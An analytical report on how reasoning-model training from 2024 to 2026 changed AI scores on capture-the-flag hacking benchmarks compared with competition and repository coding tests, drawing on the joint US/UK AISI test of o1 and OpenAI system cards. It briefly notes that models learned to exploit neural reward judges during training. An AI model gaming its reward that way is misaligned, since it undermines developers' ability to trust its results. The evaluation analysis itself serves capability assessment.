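# Reasoning-model training and its effect on AI hacking and coding scores, 2024–2026

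## What reasoning training changed, and how jumps on two benchmarks can be compared

A reasoning model is a large language model trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and other developers followed within months. Scores on mathematics and programming tests rose steeply with these releases. Scores also rose on hacking tests, which governments and developers use to judge how much a model could help an attacker.

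It is hard to compare how much reasoning training raised hacking and coding scores. Other changes came at the same time as the training, "coding" covers at least two quite different kinds of test, and a ten-point gain near the bottom of a scale is not equivalent to a ten-point gain in the middle.

### Sample, check, reinforce

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a model that had only learned to predict text, and ran the following loop 10,400 times to produce a reasoning model called R1-Zero:

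1. The model receives 32 questions and writes 16 separate attempts at each. A template tells it to put its reasoning first and its answer after.
2. A program checks every attempt. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem it runs the code on prepared test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does keeping to the format. Nothing grades the reasoning itself.
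3. The algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, where the mean and standard deviation run over the 16 attempts.
4. An update to the model makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of the others less probable. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy keep the process stable.

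If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, then, ignoring the format reward, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model can therefore learn only from problems it already solves some of the time.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although it was not rewarded for length, presumably because it was right more often when it checked its steps and tried alternatives. For its released model, R1, DeepSeek added worked examples and further rounds of training around the same loop. OpenAI gives less detail about its models, but its system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) describes the same idea, "large-scale reinforcement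 learning on chains of thought".

The whole method depends on step 2. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning tasks because models learned to exploit such judges during large-scale training. Mathematics with known answers and code with test cases don't need such a judge. Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks don't either. These are security puzzles in which the solver must find a secret string, the flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. A program can check a flag by comparing two strings, and a correct guess is almost impossible. The way these puzzles work suggests that flags are a natural reward for training, but it isn't evidence that any developer trained on them. DeepSeek says it used automatic checks for mathematics, coding and logical reasoning.

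Each attempt also has to be quick to run and check, because a training run like R1-Zero's uses more than five million of them (10,400 steps of 512). Short programs can be tested quickly, but a change to a large codebase takes much longer to evaluate, and DeepSeek gives this as the reason it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering. CTF tasks probably fall in between, because checking the flag is instant but reaching it can take a long series of commands.

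### What else arrived in late 2024

Reasoning models write far more text per answer than their predecessors, and that alone can raise a score. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that results in competition mathematics improved with more computing power, both in training and for each answer. The paper's results on Codeforces, a website that hosts live programming contests, separate these two effects unusually clearly. o1 reached a rating of 1673. OpenAI then trained it further on programming problems, and the resulting system, o1-ioi, reached 1807, a gain of 134 points. With no more training, generating many candidate programs and selecting among them raised o1-ioi's rating by another 407 points, to 2214.

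Tool use improved over the same period. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, but it did train o1 to write and execute code. In April 2025, it credited o3's better CTF results to "improved tool use and ability to make use of long rollouts", a rollout being one complete attempt. An independent study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), examined 31 failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only 2 of o1's, while giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's and 16 of o1's. The samples are small and o1's failures came from harder tasks, so these counts only hint that o1 handled long attempts better.

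Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to recover from a failed command, so tool use is not clearly a separate cause. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, likewise treats heavier reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and visible reasoning as overlapping changes. A comparison of GPT-4o with o1 therefore measures the combined effect of these changes.

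### What the security tests require

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is the main public CTF benchmark. It has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024, in six categories: cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous. For each task, the model receives a short description, some files and often the address of a server to attack. It works in a Linux system with security tools, issuing one command at a time and reading the output, until it submits a flag or runs out of turns. Each task is scored 1 or 0.

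Each task is also rated for difficulty by how long the first team to solve it in the original competition took. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024, including o1-preview, and without step-by-step guidance none solved a task that had taken the first human team longer than 11 minutes.

OpenAI uses its own, larger set of more than 100 public CTF challenges at high-school, collegiate and professional levels. It requires solutions at the collegiate and professional levels to chain together at least two exploitation steps.

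An exploitation task is narrower than a CTF task. The model must use a software flaw, known or unknown, to cause an effect that the software's owner never authorised. Many CTF puzzles require this, but many others test different skills, such as decrypting a badly encrypted message. A model's CTF score can therefore rise entirely because it got better at cryptography, without any improvement in exploitation.

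### Two kinds of coding test

Competition coding uses short, self-contained algorithm problems. On Codeforces, the model is given a problem statement, limits on running time and memory, and a few sample cases, and its program must pass the full set of tests. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects new problems from three contest sites over time, so testers can choose ones that a model is unlikely to have been trained on.

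Repository coding means changing an existing body of software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. Many of the problems were unfair, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened a sample, leaving a subset of 500. For each problem, the model gets the bug report and the codebase as it stood before the original repair, but not the tests. Its change must pass the tests that failed before that repair, without breaking others that already passed.

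Most of the 500 tasks are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that annotators expected 39% to take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, and nearly half of the tasks come from one project, Django. The main difficulty is finding the right few lines in a large codebase and changing them without side effects, rather than inventing an algorithm.

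Reasoning training should help with contest problems first, because the problem statement contains everything the solver needs, more thinking substitutes directly for insight, and solutions can be checked quickly enough to train on. OpenAI's early figures are consistent with this. Between GPT-4o and o1-preview, the Codeforces rating rose from 808 (11th percentile of contestants) to 1258 (62nd), while the score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 8.1 points. These two gains are weak evidence by themselves, because a rating and a percentage have no common unit. DeepSeek's remark that R1 showed no huge improvement on software engineering over V3, its non-reasoning sibling, is more direct evidence. The lag in software engineering may have been temporary, since o3, which had much more training than o1, scored 22.8 points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified.

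CTF tasks resemble both competition coding and repository coding. A cryptography puzzle is like a contest problem, except that the model also has a shell. Attacking a web server, like working in a repository, involves a long search through an unfamiliar system. Any comparison of hacking and coding must therefore specify the kind of coding, because the same models could show coding ahead when the comparison uses competition problems and hacking ahead when it uses repository tasks.

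### Three ways of expressing a score

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimate. Run each task $n$ times, count the $c$ successes, and average this quantity over all tasks:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n all fail. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts at each.

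The choice of k in pass@k can badly distort a comparison. OpenAI runs each CTF challenge 16 times and reports pass@12. Under the standard formula, a model that solves a challenge once in 16 runs scores 75% on it, and one that solves it 8 times scores 100%. At pass@1, those scores would be 6% and 50%. A pass@12 hacking score is therefore not directly comparable with a pass@1 coding score.

Log-odds correct for another distortion, which comes from where a score sits on the scale. For a success rate $p$, the log-odds are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. In an invented example, a hacking score rises from 10% to 20% and a coding score from 50% to 65%. Coding gained more in points, 15 against 10. But the odds on the hacking test rose from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and the odds on the coding test rose from 1:1 to 13:7, a factor of 1.86. The natural logarithms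 of those factors are 0.81 and 0.62, so the hacking test shows the larger gain in log-odds.

That reversal is uncertain. If the hacking scores came from one attempt at each of Cybench's 40 tasks, the model went from solving 4 tasks to solving 8. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the 0.81 gain is about 0.66. The standard error of the 0.62 gain on 500 coding tasks is about 0.13. The difference between the gains is 0.19, with a 95% margin of roughly ±1.3, so the result is compatible with a much larger gain on either benchmark. Repeated attempts and running both models on the same tasks narrow this margin, but 40 tasks is still a small sample. Near 0%, a single additional solved task also makes a large difference on this scale. Going from 1 task solved to 2 out of 40 adds 0.72, and the gain from a score of exactly 0% is undefined.

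The time horizon expresses a model's score as a task length instead of a percentage. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. It does not measure how long the model works. In Kwa and colleagues' formula, the log-odds of success on a task of human length $t$ are $\beta(\log h - \log t)$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the log-odds are zero and the success rate is 50%. Doubling $h$ adds the same amount, $\beta \log 2$, to the log-odds on every task. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

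This looks like the ideal common unit for hacking and coding, but three problems stand in the way.

- Equal multiples of time need not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight line. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten.
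- Human time depends on whose clock one reads. Cybench records the first team to finish in a competition. METR averages the times of contractors who succeeded, most of whom start with little context.
- METR's suite is not purely a coding test, since it includes cybersecurity tasks. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Two designs, and what would count as an answer

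Researchers can compare an older model with a newer one, or compare one model with itself at different amounts of thinking. In either case the quantity of interest is a difference between two gains:

$$D = (\text{log-odds gain on security tasks}) - (\text{log-odds gain on coding tasks})$$

Comparing an old model with a new one measures the combined effect of everything that changed between the two releases, which may include fresher data, a larger size or specific training in security as well as reasoning training. The British and American AI safety institutes' joint test of o1 in December 2024 made this kind of comparison. Such comparisons work best with a non-reasoning control, a model of similar date or size that lacks reasoning training. DeepSeek's V3 comes close to being such a control for R1, since both were built from the same base model, but most commercial releases have no control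 this close.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands, can also change. Brand and Denain note that GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 33.2% with a different scaffold. This increase is larger than o1-preview's 8.1-point gain over GPT-4o. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the group significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, so scores from before and after that date are not comparable.

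Faulty tests limit how high later models can score on the coding benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% from a much smaller check. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Because faulty tests hold coding scores down, they would make hacking scores appear to gain more. Contamination has the opposite effect, but the two errors need not cancel out. All the models that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original repairs or task texts from memory.

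A thinking switch, the setting that turns a model's chain of thought on or off or changes its length, removes most of these difficulties because the model, its knowledge and the scaffold can all stay fixed. But comparing the settings measures only how much thinking helps while the model is doing the task. With thinking off, the model still has whatever its training taught it about choosing tools or recovering from errors, so the gap between the two settings can understate the effect of that training. The gap can also overstate the effect if the developer never trained the model to work well without thinking. A large gap shows that longer reasoning helps with a task, but reasoning training may have helped even if the gap is small.

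"Cyber gained more" would mean that $D$ is above zero by more than its margin of error, with the same models, the same number of attempts and comparable scaffolds on both sides. If that holds against repository coding but not against competition coding, the claim should be limited to repository coding. "Coding gained more" would mean that $D$ is below zero by more than its margin of error, under the same conditions. "No difference" requires either a margin of error narrow enough to exclude any gap that matters, or several independent comparisons whose estimates scatter closely around zero. A statistically insignificant gap is not enough, because a 40-task benchmark will produce one most of the time, whether or not there is a real difference.

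## The British and American institutes' joint test of o1, December 2024

Before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested it on both hacking and software tasks, alongside models without reasoning training. The results in *Joint Pre-Deployment Test: OpenAI o1* (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) can be used to estimate both terms of $D$, the security gain minus the coding gain. The answer depends on which older model is the baseline. On the American tests, o1 gained more over GPT-4o in machine-learning engineering than in CTF tasks. Compared with the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released six weeks before o1, it was ahead only on the CTF tasks.

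### One loop for five models

Besides o1, the institutes tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran each model in a simple agent loop, in which it issues one command at a time and receives a record of every step so far.

On Cybench, US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks. An attempt ended when the model submitted the flag or used up its 100 messages, with one tool call per message. The tools included a command line, Python and Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software.

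For software, US AISI used MLAgentBench, which gives the agent a machine-learning problem, usually with a basic working solution, and requires it to make the result more accurate or faster. Tasks include identifying marine animals in underwater photographs and making a language model produce text more quickly. Each model again had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 messages or two hours of tool time. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% means matching the best known human result.

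The table gives the American results, with one standard error.

| Model | Cybench, single attempt | Cybench, solved within ten | MLAgentBench, single attempt | MLAgentBench, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 45.0% ± 8.0 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 81.0% ± 3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 29.8% ± 6.9 | 35.0% ± 7.6 | 48.6% ± 6.1 | 72.5% ± 9.3 |
| o1-preview | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 35.0% ± 7.6 | 48.7% ± 6.9 | 78.3% ± 5.4 |
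| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 26.2% ± 6.5 | 32.5% ± 7.6 | 30.0% ± 7.0 | 62.1% ± 8.8 |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% ± 5.8 | 27.5% ± 7.1 | 23.6% ± 5.3 | 55.9% ± 9.8 |

The published figures contain two small errors, neither large enough to change the comparisons below. o1's scores on the individual Cybench tasks average 35.5%, not the published 34.5%. The MLAgentBench averages cover eight tasks, although the text mentions nine.

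GPT-4o and the two Sonnets are non-reasoning controls, but they still did some reasoning before acting. In *Joint Pre-Deployment Test: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an earlier report on the newer Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) note that developers had trained all the models in that test to write out some reasoning before proposing an action.

### GPT-4o or Sonnet as the baseline

These are o1's leads over each of the other models, in percentage points:

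| o1's lead over | Cybench, single attempt | MLAgentBench, single attempt | Cybench, ten attempts | MLAgentBench, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +13.5 | +24.1 | +17.5 | +25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | +8.3 | +17.7 | +12.5 | +18.9 |
| o1-preview | +8.7 | −1.0 | +10.0 | +2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | +4.7 | −0.9 | +10.0 | +8.5 |

The gain of o1 over GPT-4o is nearly twice as large in machine learning as in CTFs. Compared with the newer Sonnet, o1 scores 4.7 points higher on Cybench and 0.9 points lower on MLAgentBench.

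Log-odds are a fair way to express the Cybench gains, because every attempt either finds the flag or fails. On that scale o1 gained 0.68 over GPT-4o and 0.22 over the newer Sonnet. MLAgentBench scores can't be converted to log-odds because they aren't success rates. A score of 50% could mean that the agent got halfway to the best human result every time, or that it matched that result half the time and achieved nothing the other half. The scores also depend on how good the best human entry was. A better entry would have lowered every model's score and shrunk the gaps between them, even though no model had changed. $D$ in log-odds therefore can't be calculated from the American results, and a difference in points is only a rough substitute.

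Even in points, it is uncertain whether o1's gain over GPT-4o was larger in machine learning than in CTF tasks. The standard errors in the first table mostly reflect which tasks happened to be in each benchmark. Because all the models attempted the same tasks, it is better to subtract the scores task by task and measure the spread of the differences. Calculated that way from the published task scores, the standard error of o1's gain is about 4 points on Cybench and about 7 on MLAgentBench. Both gains are clearly real. But the difference between them, 10.6 points, has a standard error of about 8, so the data are compatible with equal gains, or even with a somewhat larger gain in CTF tasks.

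Neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning training. GPT-4o comes from the same developer as o1, but the two models differ in other ways too. The newer Sonnet is closer to o1 in date, but a different company trained it on different data. It is still a useful check on the comparison with GPT-4o. It matched o1 on MLAgentBench without reasoning training, so reasoning training was not necessary to double GPT-4o's score there. On Cybench, its score was about two thirds of the way from GPT-4o's to o1's.

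o1-preview's scores are odd in this respect. OpenAI's first reasoning model was 25.1 points ahead of GPT-4o on MLAgentBench but only 4.8 points ahead on Cybench, where it did no better than the Sonnet of June 2024. Then o1 added 8.7 points on Cybench and nothing on MLAgentBench. If reasoning training caused both gains, they arrived at different stages. o1's extra training in writing and running code may explain part of the later CTF gain, although one would expect that to help with machine-learning engineering too.

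When US AISI counted each model's best result in ten attempts, o1 led the newer Sonnet by 10 points on Cybench and by 8.5 on MLAgentBench. The claim that o1 beat Sonnet only at hacking is therefore true for single attempts but mostly not for ten. The institutes note that picking the best of several attempts with the same data used for scoring slightly inflates the results, but this applies to every model.

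### The British tasks

UK AISI used 47 security challenges. Fifteen came from a public competition, and experts wrote the other 32 privately, so models were less likely to have seen those in training. Experts also graded the challenges by the skill they require. The levels include "technical non-expert", someone with some technical background but little knowledge of security, and "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

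o1 solved 79% of the non-expert challenges, and the newer Sonnet solved 90%. At apprentice level, the scores were 36% and 46%. The report's summary of the cyber findings gives o1 46% at apprentice level, the same as Sonnet, but this is probably a mistake. The detailed results have 36%, and so does the institutes' shorter web summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The 36% is itself slightly puzzling, because the report counts 13 apprentice challenges and no whole number of them comes to 36%. Five would be 38%, and Sonnet's 46% is six. The gap between the two models may be a single challenge.

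On software engineering, o1 scored 50% and the newer Sonnet 67%, this time averaged over single attempts. The tasks include building a small web service, repairing broken Linux servers and debugging small code libraries. Much of the gap comes from a group of tasks called Bugged Tools, in which the model must notice when the external tools it uses return wrong results. On these tasks, o1 scored 24%, against 72% for Sonnet and 73% for o1-preview. The US AISI and UK AISI report lists Bugged Tools under general reasoning, but the software engineering averages of 50% and 67% are correct only if Bugged Tools is included. Without it, they would be 54% and 66%.

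In the British results, o1's deficit was 10 or 11 points in security and 17 points in software, but the two aren't directly comparable because the security scores are based on ten attempts and the software scores on one. With ten attempts at the software tasks, averaging the published scores gives o1 87% and Sonnet 93%, a deficit of 6 points. The software deficit is then smaller than the security deficit, and both are small enough to be noise.

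The December report has no software score for GPT-4o, so comparing o1 with it requires the November test. GPT-4o solved 52% of UK AISI's non-expert challenges and none of the apprentice ones in November, while o1 solved 79% and 36% in December. On the same six groups of software tasks, GPT-4o averaged 48% in November and o1 averaged 56% in December. That eight-point difference is weak evidence of any improvement, because Sonnet's average on those groups rose from 66% to 75% between the two tests. With GPT-4o as the baseline, the British tests therefore point to a larger gain in security than in software, the opposite of the American tests. The comparison is again between ten attempts and one, but it suggests that the choice of software test matters as much as the choice of baseline.

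### Three cryptography tasks

o1 solved every Cybench task that any of the other models solved, plus three that none of them did, and all three were in cryptography. It solved one of them, Permuted, in all ten attempts, another in three and the third in one. Together these successes are worth 3.5 percentage points of the overall score, out of o1's 4.7-point lead over the newer Sonnet. Permuted alone is worth 2.5 points. If o1 had failed that one task, its lead would have been 2.2 points.

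On the rest of the benchmark, o1 and Sonnet were close, and o1 was not always ahead. In a web task called motp, which requires bypassing a one-time-password login, o1 succeeded in one attempt out of ten and Sonnet in six.

Reasoning training could plausibly help with cryptography, because cryptography puzzles are the CTF tasks most like contest problems. The three tasks were not trivial, since the first human teams to solve them took 36 to 65 minutes.

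The pattern could still be partly luck. Cryptography is the largest category in Cybench, with 15 of the 40 tasks, and it had the most room for improvement, with 12 of the 25 tasks that none of the other models solved. If o1's three new successes had been spread at random among those 25, all three would have been in cryptography about 10% of the time. o1 also failed nine of the 15 cryptography tasks in every attempt, including one that took the first human team to solve it only 29 minutes.

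o1's gain over GPT-4o was much broader, with higher scores in all six categories and no lower score on any task. Cryptography accounts for about a third of the total gain in task scores, slightly less than its share of the benchmark. GPT-4o only occasionally solved two of the tasks, one in reverse engineering and one in web security. o1 solved both every time, but so did both Sonnets and o1-preview. The broad part of o1's gain was therefore available without reasoning training, and only the cryptography gain remains when o1 is compared with a stronger non-reasoning model.

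There is little sign that reasoning training improved exploitation in particular. Only two Cybench tasks are in the exploitation category. o1 solved one in every attempt, but another model solved it nine times out of ten. No model solved the second task. UK AISI's challenges test this skill more thoroughly. o1 passed 71% of the exploitation challenges at non-expert level and 38% at apprentice level, within the margin of error of both Sonnets. Each challenge in finding or exploiting flaws that o1 solved was also solved by at least one other model, and the newer Sonnet solved a harder exploitation challenge that o1 did not.

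### Reruns, faulty tool calls and unequal effort

Comparison with the November test shows how much a model's scores can change on a retest. The newer Sonnet scored 26.5% on Cybench in November and 29.8% in December, with the same 40 tasks, message limit and number of attempts. That 3.3-point rise is more than two thirds of o1's lead over Sonnet. On UK AISI's apprentice challenges, Sonnet went from 36% of 14 to 46% of 13, a rise as large as its lead over o1.

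MLAgentBench scores were even less stable. Between November, when US AISI and UK AISI allowed 60 messages and five attempts, and December, the newer Sonnet's score fell from 57.3% to 48.6% and the older Sonnet's from 46.2% to 30.0%. The older Sonnet's score for speeding up a language model fell from 46.9% to 2.8%. December's new limits may explain some of these drops, but a longer message limit should not make a model worse. Against the older Sonnet's November score, o1's lead would have been 1.5 points instead of 17.7.

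The early version of o1 that the institutes tested also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, then reran the full tests. US AISI and UK AISI caution that a version of o1 better adapted to tool use might score higher on many of the tests. The problem was probably clearest on Bugged Tools, where o1 scored 49 points below o1-preview with no other obvious explanation. o1 still did well on at least one test that involved tools, beating the newer Sonnet at all three difficulty levels of GAIA, a set of assistant questions that require web browsing and reasoning.

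If the fault lowered the software scores more than the security scores, it made o1 look more specialised in hacking than it was. The way the institutes prepared their agents may have had a similar effect. US AISI used adaptations specific to o1 for Cybench. UK AISI prepared its software agent by running practice tasks on the newer Sonnet and GPT-4o and fixing the serious errors that appeared.

The comparison also favoured o1 in one way, because the institutes gave every model the same number of attempts and messages but mostly did not control for the cost of running it. Reasoning models write more per answer, so 100 messages from o1 can take much more computing than 100 from GPT-4o. This affects both Cybench and MLAgentBench, so it should inflate o1's gain on each more than it distorts the difference between the two gains. Neither gain shows what o1 would achieve for the same money. On Cybench,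 o1 also kept solving tasks later in long attempts, after the other models had levelled off.

The choice of scaffold can change the order of the models. In the original Cybench tests, o1-preview scored 10% and GPT-4o 13%, according to the copy of the public leaderboard on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities. In the institutes' tests, o1-preview was ahead by 4.8 points. Zhang and colleagues' agent kept only the original prompt and its last three exchanges, while the institutes' agent kept a record of every step and had more tools. Both rankings depend on a few tasks out of 40, so neither is strong evidence of whether the first reasoning model was better at hacking.

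The software tests are also poor substitutes for the usual coding benchmarks. Nothing in either institute's set resembles a Codeforces problem. The closest match to SWE-bench is a pair of UK AISI tasks in which the model runs the tests of a small library and fixes its bugs. Those tasks were nearly saturated, with o1 scoring 90%, o1-preview 95% and the newer Sonnet 100%. MLAgentBench scores depend on good judgement about which experiments to run, which is a different skill from repairing a large codebase. The joint test can therefore show that o1 had no clear general advantage in hacking over software work, but not whether hacking gained more than competition or repository coding.

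### An earlier test on a web server

A smaller experiment from October 2024 found a much larger security gain. Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks (2024), in *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security*, compared o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini with GPT-4o. They used a copy of Nginx, a popular web server, in which the organisers of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA had planted 14 flaws.

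For each flaw, the researchers gave the model the code that contained it, a program for feeding input to the server, and the name of the error that should result. The model had to write an input that caused the error. If it failed, it received the output, criticised its own attempt and tried again, with at most eight tries in total.

o1-preview succeeded on 11 of the 14 flaws, GPT-4o on 3 and o1-mini on 2. o1-preview solved all three that GPT-4o did, so there were eight flaws on which only o1-preview succeeded and none on which only GPT-4o did. Two equally good models would produce so lopsided a result less than 1% of the time. On the first try alone the scores were 5 and 2. o1-preview took about 90 seconds to write each input, five times as long as GPT-4o, but needed so many fewer tries that the whole test cost $31 instead of $75. In this case, unequal spending can't explain the reasoning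 model's advantage.

On Cybench the same two models were only 4.8 points apart. The gap was probably wider on the Nginx test because the model receives the faulty code at the start and doesn't have to search a system or manage a long series of commands. It has to work out from the code which input will reach the flaw, much like the self-contained cryptography problems on which o1 pulled ahead. The result is also some evidence that reasoning training helps with more than cryptography. Causing a memory error is an early step towards exploiting it, but falls well short of a working attack.

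o1-mini is an awkward case for this explanation. It is also a reasoning model, and it did slightly worse than GPT-4o. Its smaller size may have left it without the knowledge of web protocols and memory errors that the task requires, in which case longer reasoning had too little to work with.

Ristea and colleagues ran no coding benchmark, so their study gives no value for $D$. Their results can only be compared loosely with OpenAI's own coding scores for GPT-4o and o1-preview. The rise from 3 to 11 flaws out of 14 looks more like the steep rise on Codeforces than the modest one on SWE-bench Verified, as one would expect, since the task is self-contained like those on Codeforces.

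## OpenAI's own tests from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2

OpenAI publishes hacking and coding scores together in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, which extends the comparison beyond o1, the last model in the joint test. Between o3-mini (January 2025) and o3 (April 2025), scores on capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges rose more than repository coding scores but probably no more than competition coding scores. GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, roughly matched o3-mini on repository tasks but solved almost none of the hardest CTFs. Later results are harder to interpret because OpenAI's CTF scores stopped rising with GPT-5 and the company later trained some models directly on security tasks.

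### Contest and repository coding rose in step

One would expect reasoning training to help with contest problems before large codebases. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports scores on both for GPT-4o and three reasoning models, so we can test this. The table shows how much of the total rise on each benchmark came at each step.

| Step | Codeforces rating | Share of total rise | SWE-bench Verified, points | Share of total rise |
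|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | 23% | +8.1 | 21% |
| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | 22% | +8.6 | 22% |
| o1 to an early version of o3 | +1,051 | 55% | +22.8 | 58% |

Competition coding and repository coding made almost the same share of their gains with o1-preview, which suggests that competition coding did not jump first. Both improved only modestly at that stage compared with their gains from o3.

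A change of scaffold may have inflated the last gain on SWE-bench. OpenAI tested the models that came before o3-mini in Agentless, an open-source scaffold that gives the model five tries at producing a valid change to the code. It tested the released o3 in an internal scaffold with tools for editing and debugging files. If the early version of o3 also had those tools, the model itself improved by less than 22.8 points, and a larger share of the real progress in repository coding came early. That would make a lag even less likely.

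A second software test, HackerRank Astra, shows a similar pattern. It has 65 projects that each involve several files, and the model gets no sample tests. On these projects, o1-preview scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and o1 scored only 3 points higher than o1-preview, at 63.9%.

Measured in log-odds, the gain on Codeforces was about seven times the gain on SWE-bench Verified, though the comparison is rough because beating a rival isn't the same as solving a problem. Codeforces ratings follow the Elo convention from chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of beating an opponent. A gain of 450 points therefore multiplies the odds by about 13, or adds 2.6 in log-odds. On SWE-bench Verified, o1 scored 48%, according to OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*. Working backwards from that score, o1-preview scored about 39% and GPT-4o about 31%, a gain of 0.36 in log-odds.

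o3-mini shows that the two skills can come apart. It is a small reasoning model, and a chart that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss open-weight models has it at 2073 on Codeforces, 400 points above o1. In the Agentless scaffold, however, it solved only 39% of the SWE-bench tasks, 9 points fewer than o1. Longer reasoning apparently made up for a small model's limited knowledge on contest problems better than it did in other people's codebases.

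### GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training

GPT-4.5 is the most useful non-reasoning control in OpenAI's results. It improved on GPT-4o mainly through more pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI released it four weeks after o3-mini, described it as the company's largest language model, and contrasted it with its reasoning models (OpenAI, 2025).

The table compares it with three reasoning models. The CTF columns give the share of challenges solved within 12 attempts. OpenAI repaired fewer than 10% of the challenges before testing o3-mini, and it reprints the scores of o1 and earlier models only for reference. Scores are therefore comparable only from o3-mini onward.

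| Model | High-school CTFs | Collegiate CTFs | Professional CTFs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | 39%, 49.3% or 61% |
| GPT-4.5 | 53% | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 80% | 55% | 41% | 68.1% |
| o3 | 89% | 68% | 59% | 69.1% |

OpenAI has published three SWE-bench scores for o3-mini: 39% with Agentless, 61% with internal tools and a slightly different version of the model, and 49.3% in the later gpt-oss chart.

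More pre-training did improve repository coding. GPT-4.5 scored 2 to 7 points above GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the versions compared, while o1-preview scored 8.1 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 also slightly outperformed o1 on SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance software jobs, where it solved 20% of the tasks that involve writing code. In a test built from machine-learning competitions, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini each won at least a bronze medal 11% of the time.

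GPT-4.5 trailed o3-mini by much more on professional-level CTFs than on easier ones. The gap in log-odds was 2.6 at the professional level, compared with about 0.33 at both the high-school and collegiate levels. On SWE-bench, the two models were one percentage point apart if o3-mini's Agentless score is the right comparison, but OpenAI doesn't name the scaffold it used for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 had the internal tools, it should be compared with o3-mini's 61% score with those tools. In that case o3-mini was well ahead in repository coding too, although by much less than on professional CTFs.

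The gap between 2% and 21% at the professional level is the clearest sign in OpenAI's data that reasoning training helps with difficult security puzzles in a way that more pre-training does not, but it rests on few tasks. OpenAI says only that it uses more than 100 challenges in all. If the professional level has 35 to 50 of them, the gap is six to nine challenges.

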